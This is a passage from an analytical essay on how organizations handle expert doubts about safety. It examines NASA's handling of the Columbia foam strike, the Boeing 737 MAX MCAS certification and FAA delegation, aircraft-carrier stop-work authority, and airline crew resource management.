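| Request | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Page to Hale, January 17 | Hale called a Defense Department representative on January 22, and the military began planning |
| Bob White of United Space Alliance to Lambert Austin, a NASA manager, January 21 | Austin called another military office, but said he was only gathering information |
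| Rocha to Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering department, January 21 | Shack replied the next day that the office in charge of the orbiter was not requesting images |

On the morning of January 22, Austin told Ham what he and Hale had done. According to the Board's reconstruction, Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA canceled the military's work within 90 minutes of requesting it.

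According to notes from that day, Ham said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. Managers also said that earlier images had been poor. But nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and the Board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out. The managers were judging a technology outside their field without asking the people who ran it.

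The team thought the cancellation was a refusal of its own request, but it was partly a response to Hale's calls. Rocha had also sent the request through the engineering department instead of the channel for a flight in progress, so managers saw it as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

### The message Rocha did not send

That afternoon Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "the wrong (and bordering on irresponsible) answer". He warned of potentially grave hazards and recalled the NASA posters telling staff to say so if something was not safe. He printed the message and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He later told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and that, having raised the matter with Shack, he would defer to management's judgment.

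Rocha used the word "defer", but he still thought the managers were wrong, so he was closer to obeying them than deferring to them. The next day Barbara Conte of Mission Control offered to seek images through her own department. Rocha declined because he expected the shuttle's managers to refuse again. Conte raised the matter anyway with a flight director, who checked with a colleague and called it "a dead issue".

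Rocha did defer a few days later. On January 26 he told two Boeing analysts that he was worried about the overall analysis. They said they were confident in it, and he wrote to his managers that damage near the landing gear would not endanger the flight. On January 27 an engineering manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed that the strike was not a safety issue, and they all said yes. Most of the engineers still wanted photographs, but the manager had asked only for their overall judgment.

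### The tile specialist and the carbon panels

Ham and other managers relied heavily on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer at Johnson Space Center whom they regarded as an expert on the heat shield. He knew tiles well, but the Board noted that he was not an expert on reinforced carbon-carbon, the material on the wing's leading edge.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Michael Stoner, United Space Alliance | Colleagues, including a senior manager | The carbon panels are "extremely resilient", and Mike Gordon, who manages them, agrees that there is no serious threat |
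| January 21 | Don McCormack, who ran the flight's engineering support room | Ham's team | The foam hit "somewhere on the left wing leading edge" |
| January 22 | Schomburg | Ralph Roe, head of shuttle engineering | Large foam could burn a hole at 200 to 400 tile locations, but he expects only a shallow gouge; he does not mention the panels |
| January 22 | Austin | Ham | The panels are among the most critical areas, and Schomburg can explain better |
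| January 22 | Rocha | His managers and other engineers | The panels are among the most critical areas, and the analysis will stay uncertain without images |
| January 24 | McCormack | Ham's team | The foam might have hit the panels, but he sees no issue if it did |

Ham could have noticed the mismatch. She knew that the foam had hit near the edge, and Austin had told her by e-mail that the panels mattered. But Austin also referred her to Schomburg about the panels. NASA grouped the tiles and the panels under the name Thermal Protection System, so an expert on that system sounded like an expert on both. Austin's e-mail arrived hours after Ham had stopped the request for images. The Board wrote that managers took Schomburg's word "as gospel".

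Gordon, the manager responsible for the panels, had also thought they were safe, so consulting the right specialist might have produced the same wrong answer. He gave that opinion on the first afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, and partly because the debris did not look big enough to be dangerous. Nobody seems to have asked him again after the team estimated its size.

### A summary of a summary

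On January 24 the team briefed McCormack in a room so crowded that people lined the hallway. The engineers stressed how uncertain they were, but concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. The slide with the 640-fold gap in its last line had a title saying that the test data indicated "conservatism". Edward Tufte, who had criticized the Challenger charts, suggested that "irrelevance" would have been a better word.

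An hour later McCormack summarized the briefing to Ham's team without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size and where it had hit, but not how much larger the foam was than the test pieces. Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and McCormack said yes. Schomburg agreed, though some people listening by telephone could not hear him. Nobody asked a technical question. The Board found that members of Ham's team felt pressure to stay quiet on subjects outside their own specialty. The night before, a flight director had told the crew that experts had no concern about the tiles or the panels.

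NASA's safety staff were no more independent. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's top safety official, said he would defer to the shuttle's managers about images. Safety representatives attended the meetings but only listened and agreed. The approvals traced back from the safety office to the managers, then to McCormack, the team and Boeing's analysts, and finally to tests on pieces no larger than three cubic inches. Graham Warwick reported that Hal Gehman, the Board's chairman, named the organizational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances".

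### Needing pictures to show the need for pictures

A manager at United Space Alliance had told Madera that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, but the managers required the engineers to prove that the wing was in danger before NASA would seek images, and the engineers could not prove it without them.

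Requesting photographs should require much less evidence of damage than attempting a rescue. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 1-in-100 chance of fatal damage, an even chance that photographs would reveal it, and an even chance that a rescue would then work. On those figures, the photographs had a 1-in-400 chance of saving the seven crew members. Ham worried that turning the shuttle toward a camera would interrupt the crew's experiments, which is a minor loss by comparison.

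Pictures could not have saved the crew if a rescue was impossible, as Ham believed, and as Schomburg believed in the case of severe tile damage. After the accident, the Board asked NASA whether a rescue could have been done. NASA found that by working around the clock it could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready by February 10, and that Columbia's crew could have stretched their supplies until February 15. The plan was "challenging but feasible", but everything had to go smoothly, and Atlantis's crew of four would have faced the same risk from foam.

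A rescue also depended on NASA confirming the damage before January 22. In its study, NASA assumed that managers would ask for images by January 18, that the images would be inconclusive, and that astronauts would then go outside to look. Rocha sent his request late on January 21, probably too late for this plan. Page's request came early enough, but Hale did not call the military about it until January 22.

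### The comparison with Challenger

The Board found that NASA had repeated much of what went wrong in 1986. Before both accidents, formal reviews accepted damage that the design did not allow. In both cases managers asked worried engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, and engineers with doubts said nothing when the person in charge asked for comments. Both times, NASA also relied on a contractor's uncertain analysis.

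Diane Vaughan wrote most of this chapter of the report, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The chapter therefore does not independently support her theory of the normalization of deviance, although the e-mails and transcripts are evidence regardless of who selected them.

The two cases also differed in important ways. Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who opposed the launch, while Columbia's engineers concluded that the flight was safe and managers refused them the means of checking. Columbia's engineers had more than a week, compared with one evening for Thiokol's, and hundreds of people had received the video of the strike. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy explains little about why Ham did not ask the team whether it wanted images. The Board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam, as there had been about O-rings.

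### Were the warnings clear only in hindsight?

The e-mails that now look prophetic were mixed with reassuring ones at the time, and foam had hit shuttles for two decades without destroying one. Even the worried engineers were mostly worried about something other than what destroyed Columbia. Rocha's unsent message was about tiles and the landing gear, and engineers at NASA's Langley center were studying a landing with two flat tires. The Board accepted part of this objection about hindsight, and wrote that the significance of the foam and the O-rings became clear only in retrospect.

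The objection shows that managers could not have been expected to know there was a hole in the wing, but it does little to justify their decision not to look. By January 24 engineers had told them that the strike was unusually large, that its location was uncertain and that the carbon panels were a critical area. Crater had first predicted that the foam would go through the tile, and the slide showed how far the foam strike was outside the test conditions. Ham had also called the case for flying with foam loss "lousy".

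Past flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. In January 2003 NASA knew of only four earlier flights that had lost foam from this part of the tank. Even if each such loss had carried a 1-in-10 risk of disaster, there would have been about a 66% chance that all four flights returned safely.

Even without understanding carbon panels, Ham or Roe could have asked Schomburg and Gordon which tests of foam against the panels their confidence was based on. The investigators found no such tests.

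## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the airplane in March 2017 and left most of the checking to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf.

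*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of Boeing's internal decisions. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, is more technical. The FAA commissioned it from a team that included specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

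### What MCAS did

In 2011, Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing decided to update the 737, a design from the 1960s, because it thought it had no time to develop a new airplane. The new, larger engines would not fit in the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher. This changed how the airplane handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a steep, fast test turn, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, and FAA rules required a smoother response.

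Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The first version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, worked only at high speed, in conditions airline flights do not normally meet, and could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the airplane handled badly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, Boeing's program leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees, over four times as far.

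The airplane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. These sensors stick out near the nose, where jetways and birds can hit them. Bloomberg counted at least 140 damaged sensors on US airplanes since the early 1990s, in an analysis the House committee cites. Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for an Air Force tanker. It took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

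### An assumption about four seconds

Boeing relied on pilots to make up for the single sensor. It assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the crew would respond correctly within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. After about nine seconds it would move the full 2.5 degrees.

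The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot who deliberately triggers a fault must wait before correcting it, often one second for recognizing the fault and three for reacting. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seemed to have treated this instruction as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. The three seconds dated from the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and the reviewers found no studies that supported the guidance. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer delays, even when the pilots expected something to go wrong.

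Safety engineers rate each possible failure by how much harm it could do. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be and whether the system needs a backup. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it did not rate a false activation as serious enough to require a second sensor.

Boeing's safety analysis used a second number from flight-test guidance. For a false activation that it rated "hazardous", Boeing had to show a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the system's chance of failing by the number from the guidance, a 1-in-1,000 chance that the airplane would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system itself had to meet a standard of only 1 in 10,000. The reviewers thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, not for calculating the probability of an accident.

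Specialists in several fields relied on the idea that pilots would cope, and each relied on someone else for it.

| Who | What they decided | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the FAA's test guidance | Test pilots should wait about four seconds | No study that the reviewers could find |
| Boeing's safety analysts | A false activation did not require a second sensor | The FAA's guidance |
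| Boeing engineers and test pilots, 2016 | Repeated activation did not require a redesign | Pilots' usual techniques |
| Boeing's chief project engineer | The stronger MCAS could go ahead | His engineers' advice |
| An FAA official | The pilots' manual could leave MCAS out | Boeing's description of when MCAS worked |

This chain of appeals to authority was unsound by Hardwig's standard, because it did not end with anyone who had good evidence about airline pilots.

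### The simulator test of 2012

Some of Boeing's own evidence suggested that pilots might not respond to a false activation of MCAS in time. In November 2012, more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a flight simulator. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic" because the airplane had gained too much speed to recover.

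From July 2015, Boeing included the result in an internal document on MCAS's requirements, next to a statement that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds. By 2018 the result had appeared in at least six versions of the document. The version dated March 30, 2016 also gave the new limit of 2.5 degrees, so anyone who read it could have asked whether a slow response had become more dangerous. But Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed.

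At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and Boeing said no rule had required it to share the document.

One slow response does not show how airline pilots usually react, and Boeing's figure for typical pilots may have been about right for the simulator. The typical reaction time was still the wrong figure to design for, because thousands of crews would fly the airplane and it had to be safe with the slow ones too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sensor fault triggers MCAS on one flight in 100,000 and that one crew in 20 responds too slowly. That would cause one crash every 2 million flights, a higher rate than the worldwide average at the time for all causes together, which was one fatal airliner crash every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

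Pilots also probably had an easier task in the simulator than in a real emergency. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and made the speed and altitude readings wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody at Boeing or the FAA had singled out MCAS for extra study of how pilots would deal with it, so nobody designed tests of how they would.

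A late response could also make recovery harder. Pilots could cut the electric power to the stabilizer, but if they did so before returning it to a normal position, they had to turn a wheel by hand to move it. The force needed to turn the wheel grew with the airplane's speed and with the distance the stabilizer had moved. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force.

Three crews are known to have faced a false activation. The first flew the Lion Air airplane the day before it crashed. They regained control after a third pilot, riding in the spare seat, told them to use the cutout switches. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked. On their flight, MCAS pushed the airplane's nose down more than 20 times.

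### Questions that colleagues answered

Boeing engineers asked about both of MCAS's main weaknesses before the FAA certified the airplane. In December 2015, an engineer who also represented the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. In June 2016, MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to adjust the stabilizer, and the same engineer recommended looking into it further.

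Two days after that flight, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was faulty. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not, and neither crash would have happened if it had. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that the pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and over time end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

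That comment described what later happened on both flights, but it did not change the outcome. In notes from a June 22 review meeting, the problem was described as an "easy fix" with "no real requirement violation". Boeing later told the committee that a group of technical experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated activation, and concluded that crews could manage with well-understood techniques.

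The engineer who had asked about the single sensor may have found these answers convincing. They came from people who knew the software or flew the airplane, and an engineer in another field would often be right to defer to them. But the FAA never heard that its own representative had been worried. Like the manager in the invented launch review, it received only an overall judgment.

"No requirement violation" also implied that an engineer with a concern had to show that the design broke a rule. No rule covered this use of the stabilizer. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. According to the House committee, a draft of that review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no "noncompliances".

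### What pilots and the FAA knew

Boeing relied on pilots to step in if the sensor failed, while making it harder for them to do so. About three hours after program leaders approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS only operated far outside normal flight. The official agreed without knowing that MCAS had been made stronger. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew either.

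Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 airplanes, Boeing would owe a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required such training. In 2013, a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed-trim system. They wrote in their minutes that emphasizing it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved the plan.

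Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The House committee accepts that some documents did so. But telling various officials that a system exists does not ensure that any of them understands how it has changed.

Another safeguard, an alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of the fleet because of a software error. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, and an authorized representative agreed to leave the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. Collins Aerospace, which supplied the software, believed that Boeing had told the airlines. Lion Air's manual, dated a year after the discovery, described the alert as though it worked.

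### How delegated certification works

The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner itself. US law allows it to delegate some of the work to qualified people in the industry. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, which Boeing joined in 2009, some Boeing employees examine the company's designs and decide on the FAA's behalf whether they meet the rules. In its reports, the FAA calls these employees authorized representatives or unit members. Boeing pays them, and they work alongside the engineers whose designs they assess. A separate FAA office in the Seattle area oversees them.

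By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It had originally planned for its own staff to approve two of the safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the airplane.

The FAA could still have checked the work it had delegated, but doing so would have been difficult. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the oversight office was understaffed and that some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical aspects of the program. Boeing did not update several certification documents after it extended MCAS to low speeds. Information about the system was spread across many documents and went to separate groups within the FAA, so few people there could have seen all of it.

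The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 "issue papers" on questions that needed special attention, and none was about MCAS. The reviewers believed that FAA staff would probably have asked for one if they had understood how MCAS used the stabilizer. The reviewers also thought such a paper would have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that the pilot moves with the control column. This is plausible, but the reviewers already knew how the airplanes had crashed.

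Without that understanding, the FAA's approval added little to Boeing's. The FAA relied on the same documents as Boeing, so it could not catch what they left out, as in the example of four reviewers who share the same test records.

### Pressure on the people who sign

Authorized representatives may also hesitate to report a problem because their employer would bear the cost. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding representatives said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also heard of signs of undue pressure on representatives working on the MAX.

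These figures are troubling, but they do not show that pressure changed a decision about MCAS. In the e-mails about the sensor and the repeated activations, colleagues reassured the engineer with technical arguments. People who feel pressure may accept such reassurance more readily, but we could not tell that from the e-mails.

FAA specialists had conflicts with their own managers, so replacing Boeing's representatives with government employees would not have removed the problem. One dispute was over the risk that fragments from a failing engine could damage the MAX's rudder cable. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, recommended against accepting Boeing's proposal for meeting the safety rule, but FAA managers accepted it. In a later FAA survey, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report safety issues.

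### The case for keeping delegation

In January 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the US transportation secretary considered the delegation system effective and recommended improving it rather than abandoning it. But it found that communication about the MAX was sometimes fragmented, and that the rules had not required anyone to assess the risk to the airplane's operation as a whole.

The international reviewers similarly noted that most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. The manufacturer's engineers usually know a new system best, and a regulator that did all of this work itself might do much of it worse.

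Supporters can also point out that US airlines had only one passenger death in the more than ten years before the reviewers reported. This is much better evidence than the shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger, since it covers many millions of flights. But the FAA certified the designs of many of those airplanes before Boeing received its current authority in 2009, so the record is weaker evidence about delegating 79 of 91 plans.

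The advisory committee was probably right that ending delegation would be a mistake. But its defense of delegation depends on the FAA knowing enough to notice when a harmless system becomes dangerous, and with MCAS the agency did not. The FAA can delegate most of the checking, but it needs enough specialists of its own to decide which parts to do itself.

### The 2024 panel and Boeing's reforms

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors, and the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an airplane's flight path without a command from the pilot. Boeing could no longer say, as it had about the 2012 test, that it was not required to share what it knew about such a system.

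The act also ordered an outside review of how companies such as Boeing manage safety and delegated work. The review panel began work in March 2023, and the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* presented its findings in February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, considered seven surveys, held over 250 interviews and met employees at six company sites. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

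The panel's best-known finding was a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture. Boeing's written safety procedures followed international standards, but they were complicated and kept changing, and employees were often confused about their roles. Some interviewees, including unit members, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The panel also thought that Boeing gave too little weight to human factors, the study of how people use machines, and too little say to pilots. The mistaken assumption about four seconds concerned both human factors and piloting.

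Boeing had changed how its unit members were managed so that other managers had fewer chances to interfere with them. The panel considered this an improvement, but found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first. Unit members could therefore still receive smaller raises for refusing a signature, even when they had the formal power to refuse it.

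The panel's task did not include investigating particular accidents, and much of its evidence concerned what employees believed. Those beliefs matter even if they are mistaken, because employees who expect retaliation may keep quiet.

In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that should have held it in place. Boeing later said that employees were using Speak Up, its internal channel for safety concerns, far more. The number of reports alone does not show whether employees trusted the channel more or had more to report.

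In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA, in one of them, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the unit member had found, and said, that the airplane did not meet the standards.

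Two weeks later, the FAA began letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. It had taken this work back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare its own findings with Boeing's on similar airplanes. The comparison is a better test of whether to trust the company than a survey or a count of reports, although it covers defects in individual airplanes and not design mistakes like those in MCAS.

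### Engineers against managers

Parts of the MAX's history fit the familiar story of managers overruling engineers to save money or time. Boeing's program leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Managers rejected an engineer's request for an extra speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, warned the head of the program that production pressure was endangering safety. Pierson testified that when he said the military would have stopped the line, the program head replied that the military was not a profit-making organization.

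The story fits MCAS itself much less well. The four-second assumption came from technical guidance, and engineers based the hazard rating on it. An engineer gave the wrong answer about what MCAS would do with a faulty sensor. Test pilots were among those who discounted the concern about repeated activation. Even the plan to play down MCAS came from a meeting that no senior officials attended.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the stronger MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had judged a false activation to be catastrophic. He told the House committee that he had relied on the program's engineers. Unlike the managers in the Challenger case, who heard their engineers' objections and rejected them, Teal accepted his engineers' conclusion and apparently did not learn the facts that would have given him reason to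 question it.

Managers still influenced the engineers by making it a design goal to avoid simulator training. Finding that pilots could not cope with MCAS would have threatened that goal, which gave people a reason not to examine the four-second figure closely. But the goal does not explain where the figure came from, because the guidance was decades old and Boeing made similar assumptions about pilots for its other airplanes.

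If engineers had had more power over managers, Boeing might have kept the extra speed indicator, and the FAA might have made a different decision about the rudder cable. Boeing probably still would not have added a second sensor to MCAS, because most of the engineers and test pilots who considered the question thought the airplane was safe without one.

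## Rules that let the better-informed person stop the work

Before the Challenger, Columbia and 737 MAX accidents, people close to the work had doubts but no authority to act on them. Some organizations let such a person stop the work first and explain afterward. Others give junior staff a set way to object to a superior's decision. Either kind of rule helps only if somebody has noticed a problem, so neither would have helped in the invented launch review, where nobody noticed that the leak limit was outdated.

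### Aircraft-carrier flight decks

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how US Navy carriers launch and land aircraft. The research team followed two ships, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific. During flight operations the crews worked together almost as equals, rather than through the formal orders and salutes the team had expected. Officers from different units planned the next day's flying by arguing with one another, and asked a superior to decide only when they could not agree, which was rare.

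Events on an aircraft carrier's flight deck can move too fast for anyone to ask permission. Even the lowest-ranked sailor has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately if they see a danger. Superiors may criticize the sailor's judgment later, but they do not punish a mistaken stop, and they often praise a correct one in public. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. Officers sent airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

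Authority on a carrier also shifts with the pace of work, as La Porte and Paula Consolini described in a 1991 paper. According to *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, Psych Safety's summary of that paper, the crew follow rank in quiet periods but defer to skill in busy ones, so a junior specialist can then direct a superior. In an emergency they switch to roles they have rehearsed.

Many people also check each critical step. Before each landing, four crews in different compartments set the engines that control the cables that catch the airplane. If the setting is for too heavy an airplane, the cable can tear the hook off the airplane. If it is for too light an airplane, the airplane can roll off the end of the deck. The four crews are unlikely to make the same mistake unless the tower gives them all the wrong weight, so as many as a dozen people listen in on the settings. The carrier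 Enterprise had made about a million settings without losing an aircraft to a reported error. Rochlin and colleagues estimated that serious uncorrected errors occur about once in a million settings. At that rate, a ship would have a 37% chance of such a record.

Any sailor on the deck could stop a landing, but that power did not extend to the ship's schedule or to a whole exercise. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy a "can-do" organization that was reluctant to admit it was not ready. A cost-saving cut took two weeks from one carrier's training time, so its crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, at visibly higher risk.

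### Deference to expertise

Weick and Sutcliffe made "deference to expertise" one of their five principles for reliable organizations. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, summarizes the principle as letting decisions "migrate" to the people with the expertise to make them and loosening hierarchy when work is busiest.

A rule that lets someone stop the work is more about who decides than about what anyone believes. When a landing signal officer waves off an approaching airplane, the pilot has to go around even if the approach seemed fine from the cockpit. The pilot may or may not accept the officer's judgment, and the rule is easier to follow because nobody has to change their mind first.

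Neither rank nor reputation shows who has the relevant knowledge now. Rank shows who is responsible for a decision, and reputation shows who people think knew the answer to similar questions before. In December 1990 an airliner taxied onto an active runway at Detroit in poor visibility, and another airliner hit it while taking off, killing eight people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) partly blamed "a virtual reversal of roles" between the pilots of the taxiing airplane, according to its *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994). The captain, who had just returned from years of medical leave, had relied on a first officer who seemed to know the airport well but did not. Columbia's managers made a similar mistake when they relied on a tile specialist for advice about carbon panels.

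According to Psych Safety, the same body of theory also recommends being skeptical and double-checking rather than deferring. A crew can both defer and double-check if it stops when a specialist says to and checks the reasons afterward. Going ahead on a specialist's word and checking afterward would be much riskier, because a mistaken go-ahead may be fatal, while stopping by mistake usually does little harm.

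### The objections of Perrow and Sagan

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, and failures spread too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow thought no organization could fully provide both the freedom to improvise on the spot that unforeseen interactions call for and the central control and drilled responses that fast-spreading failures call for. La Porte and Consolini's account of authority that shifts with the pace of work is a partial answer, but it depends on the crew recognizing which kind of situation they are in.

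Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had an excellent public safety record, but he found many near-accidents, including some that safety systems had caused. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Sagan also argued that people take less care when they know a backup exists, and that organizations learn little from near-accidents if reporting them harms careers.

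Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) place Perrow and Sagan in one camp, and La Porte, Roberts, Rochlin and Weick in the other. The carrier research is weaker evidence than its fame suggests because the researchers chose organizations that already had good records, so they could not tell whether organizations with bad records followed the same practices. *Organizing for Reliability*, to which Karlene Roberts of the original team contributed, acknowledges that the units the team studied did not necessarily represent the whole organization.

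The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. But over the same decades it also adopted angled decks, better landing aids and standard procedures, so the decline does not show how much the right to stop work contributed.

Carrier crews also get far more practice than the people who approve rockets or new airliners. A typical deployment includes 8,000 to 10,000 landings, and everyone sees within seconds whether each one went well. NASA had only 24 shuttle flights to learn from before the Challenger accident. Perrow and Sagan's pessimism therefore seems better justified for rare, complicated decisions than for landing airplanes. But neither gives a good reason to deny a sailor the power to stop a landing.

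### Teaching first officers to challenge captains

Airlines began training crews to speak up after several accidents in which someone in the cockpit had noticed the danger. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway on the island of Tenerife, killing 583 people. One captain had started his takeoff without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other airplane was off the runway, and the captain said it was. The next year, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem, until the airplane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other two crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not insisted. NASA held a workshop on such accidents in 1979, and in 1981 United started a training program in what is now called crew resource management.

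The NTSB's 1994 study covered 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 that investigators had blamed at least partly on the crew's actions. It found 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge another crew member's error. These 70 failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. In 53 cases, investigators had listed the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

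Crews let some kinds of error pass much more often than others, as counts from the study show.

| Type of error | Errors found | Unchallenged | Share unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decisions | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling the airplane | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures | 73 | 11 | 15% |

A first officer can point out a forgotten switch without much awkwardness because the captain is plainly wrong, but questioning a captain's decision can look like a challenge to their authority. The decisions that went unchallenged were mostly failures to act, such as continuing an approach the captain should have abandoned. The NTSB pointed out that a failure to act gives no clear signal of when to speak, so a first officer may wait, hoping the captain will correct it.

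The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. Among the 15 accidents where the comparison seemed fairest, the captain was flying in 13. If each pilot flew half the time, the captain would be flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents by chance only about once in 270 tries. The NTSB drew no firm conclusion from this pattern. Captains who are flying may be harder to challenge, but they also have less attention to spare for decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying themselves.

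The study could not distinguish first officers who failed to notice an error from those who noticed and kept quiet. Assertiveness training would help only the second group. Many first officers may also have sincerely trusted the captain's judgment over their own, since more than half were in their first year in the job.

In the 1990s Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, set out four steps for first officers to escalate a challenge.

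| Step | What the first officer does during a bad approach |
|---|---|
| Probe | Asks, "Are you happy with this speed?" |
| Alert | Says, "We're 20 knots too fast to land safely" |
| Challenge | Says, "Captain, you have to go around now" |
| Emergency action | Takes the controls and goes around |

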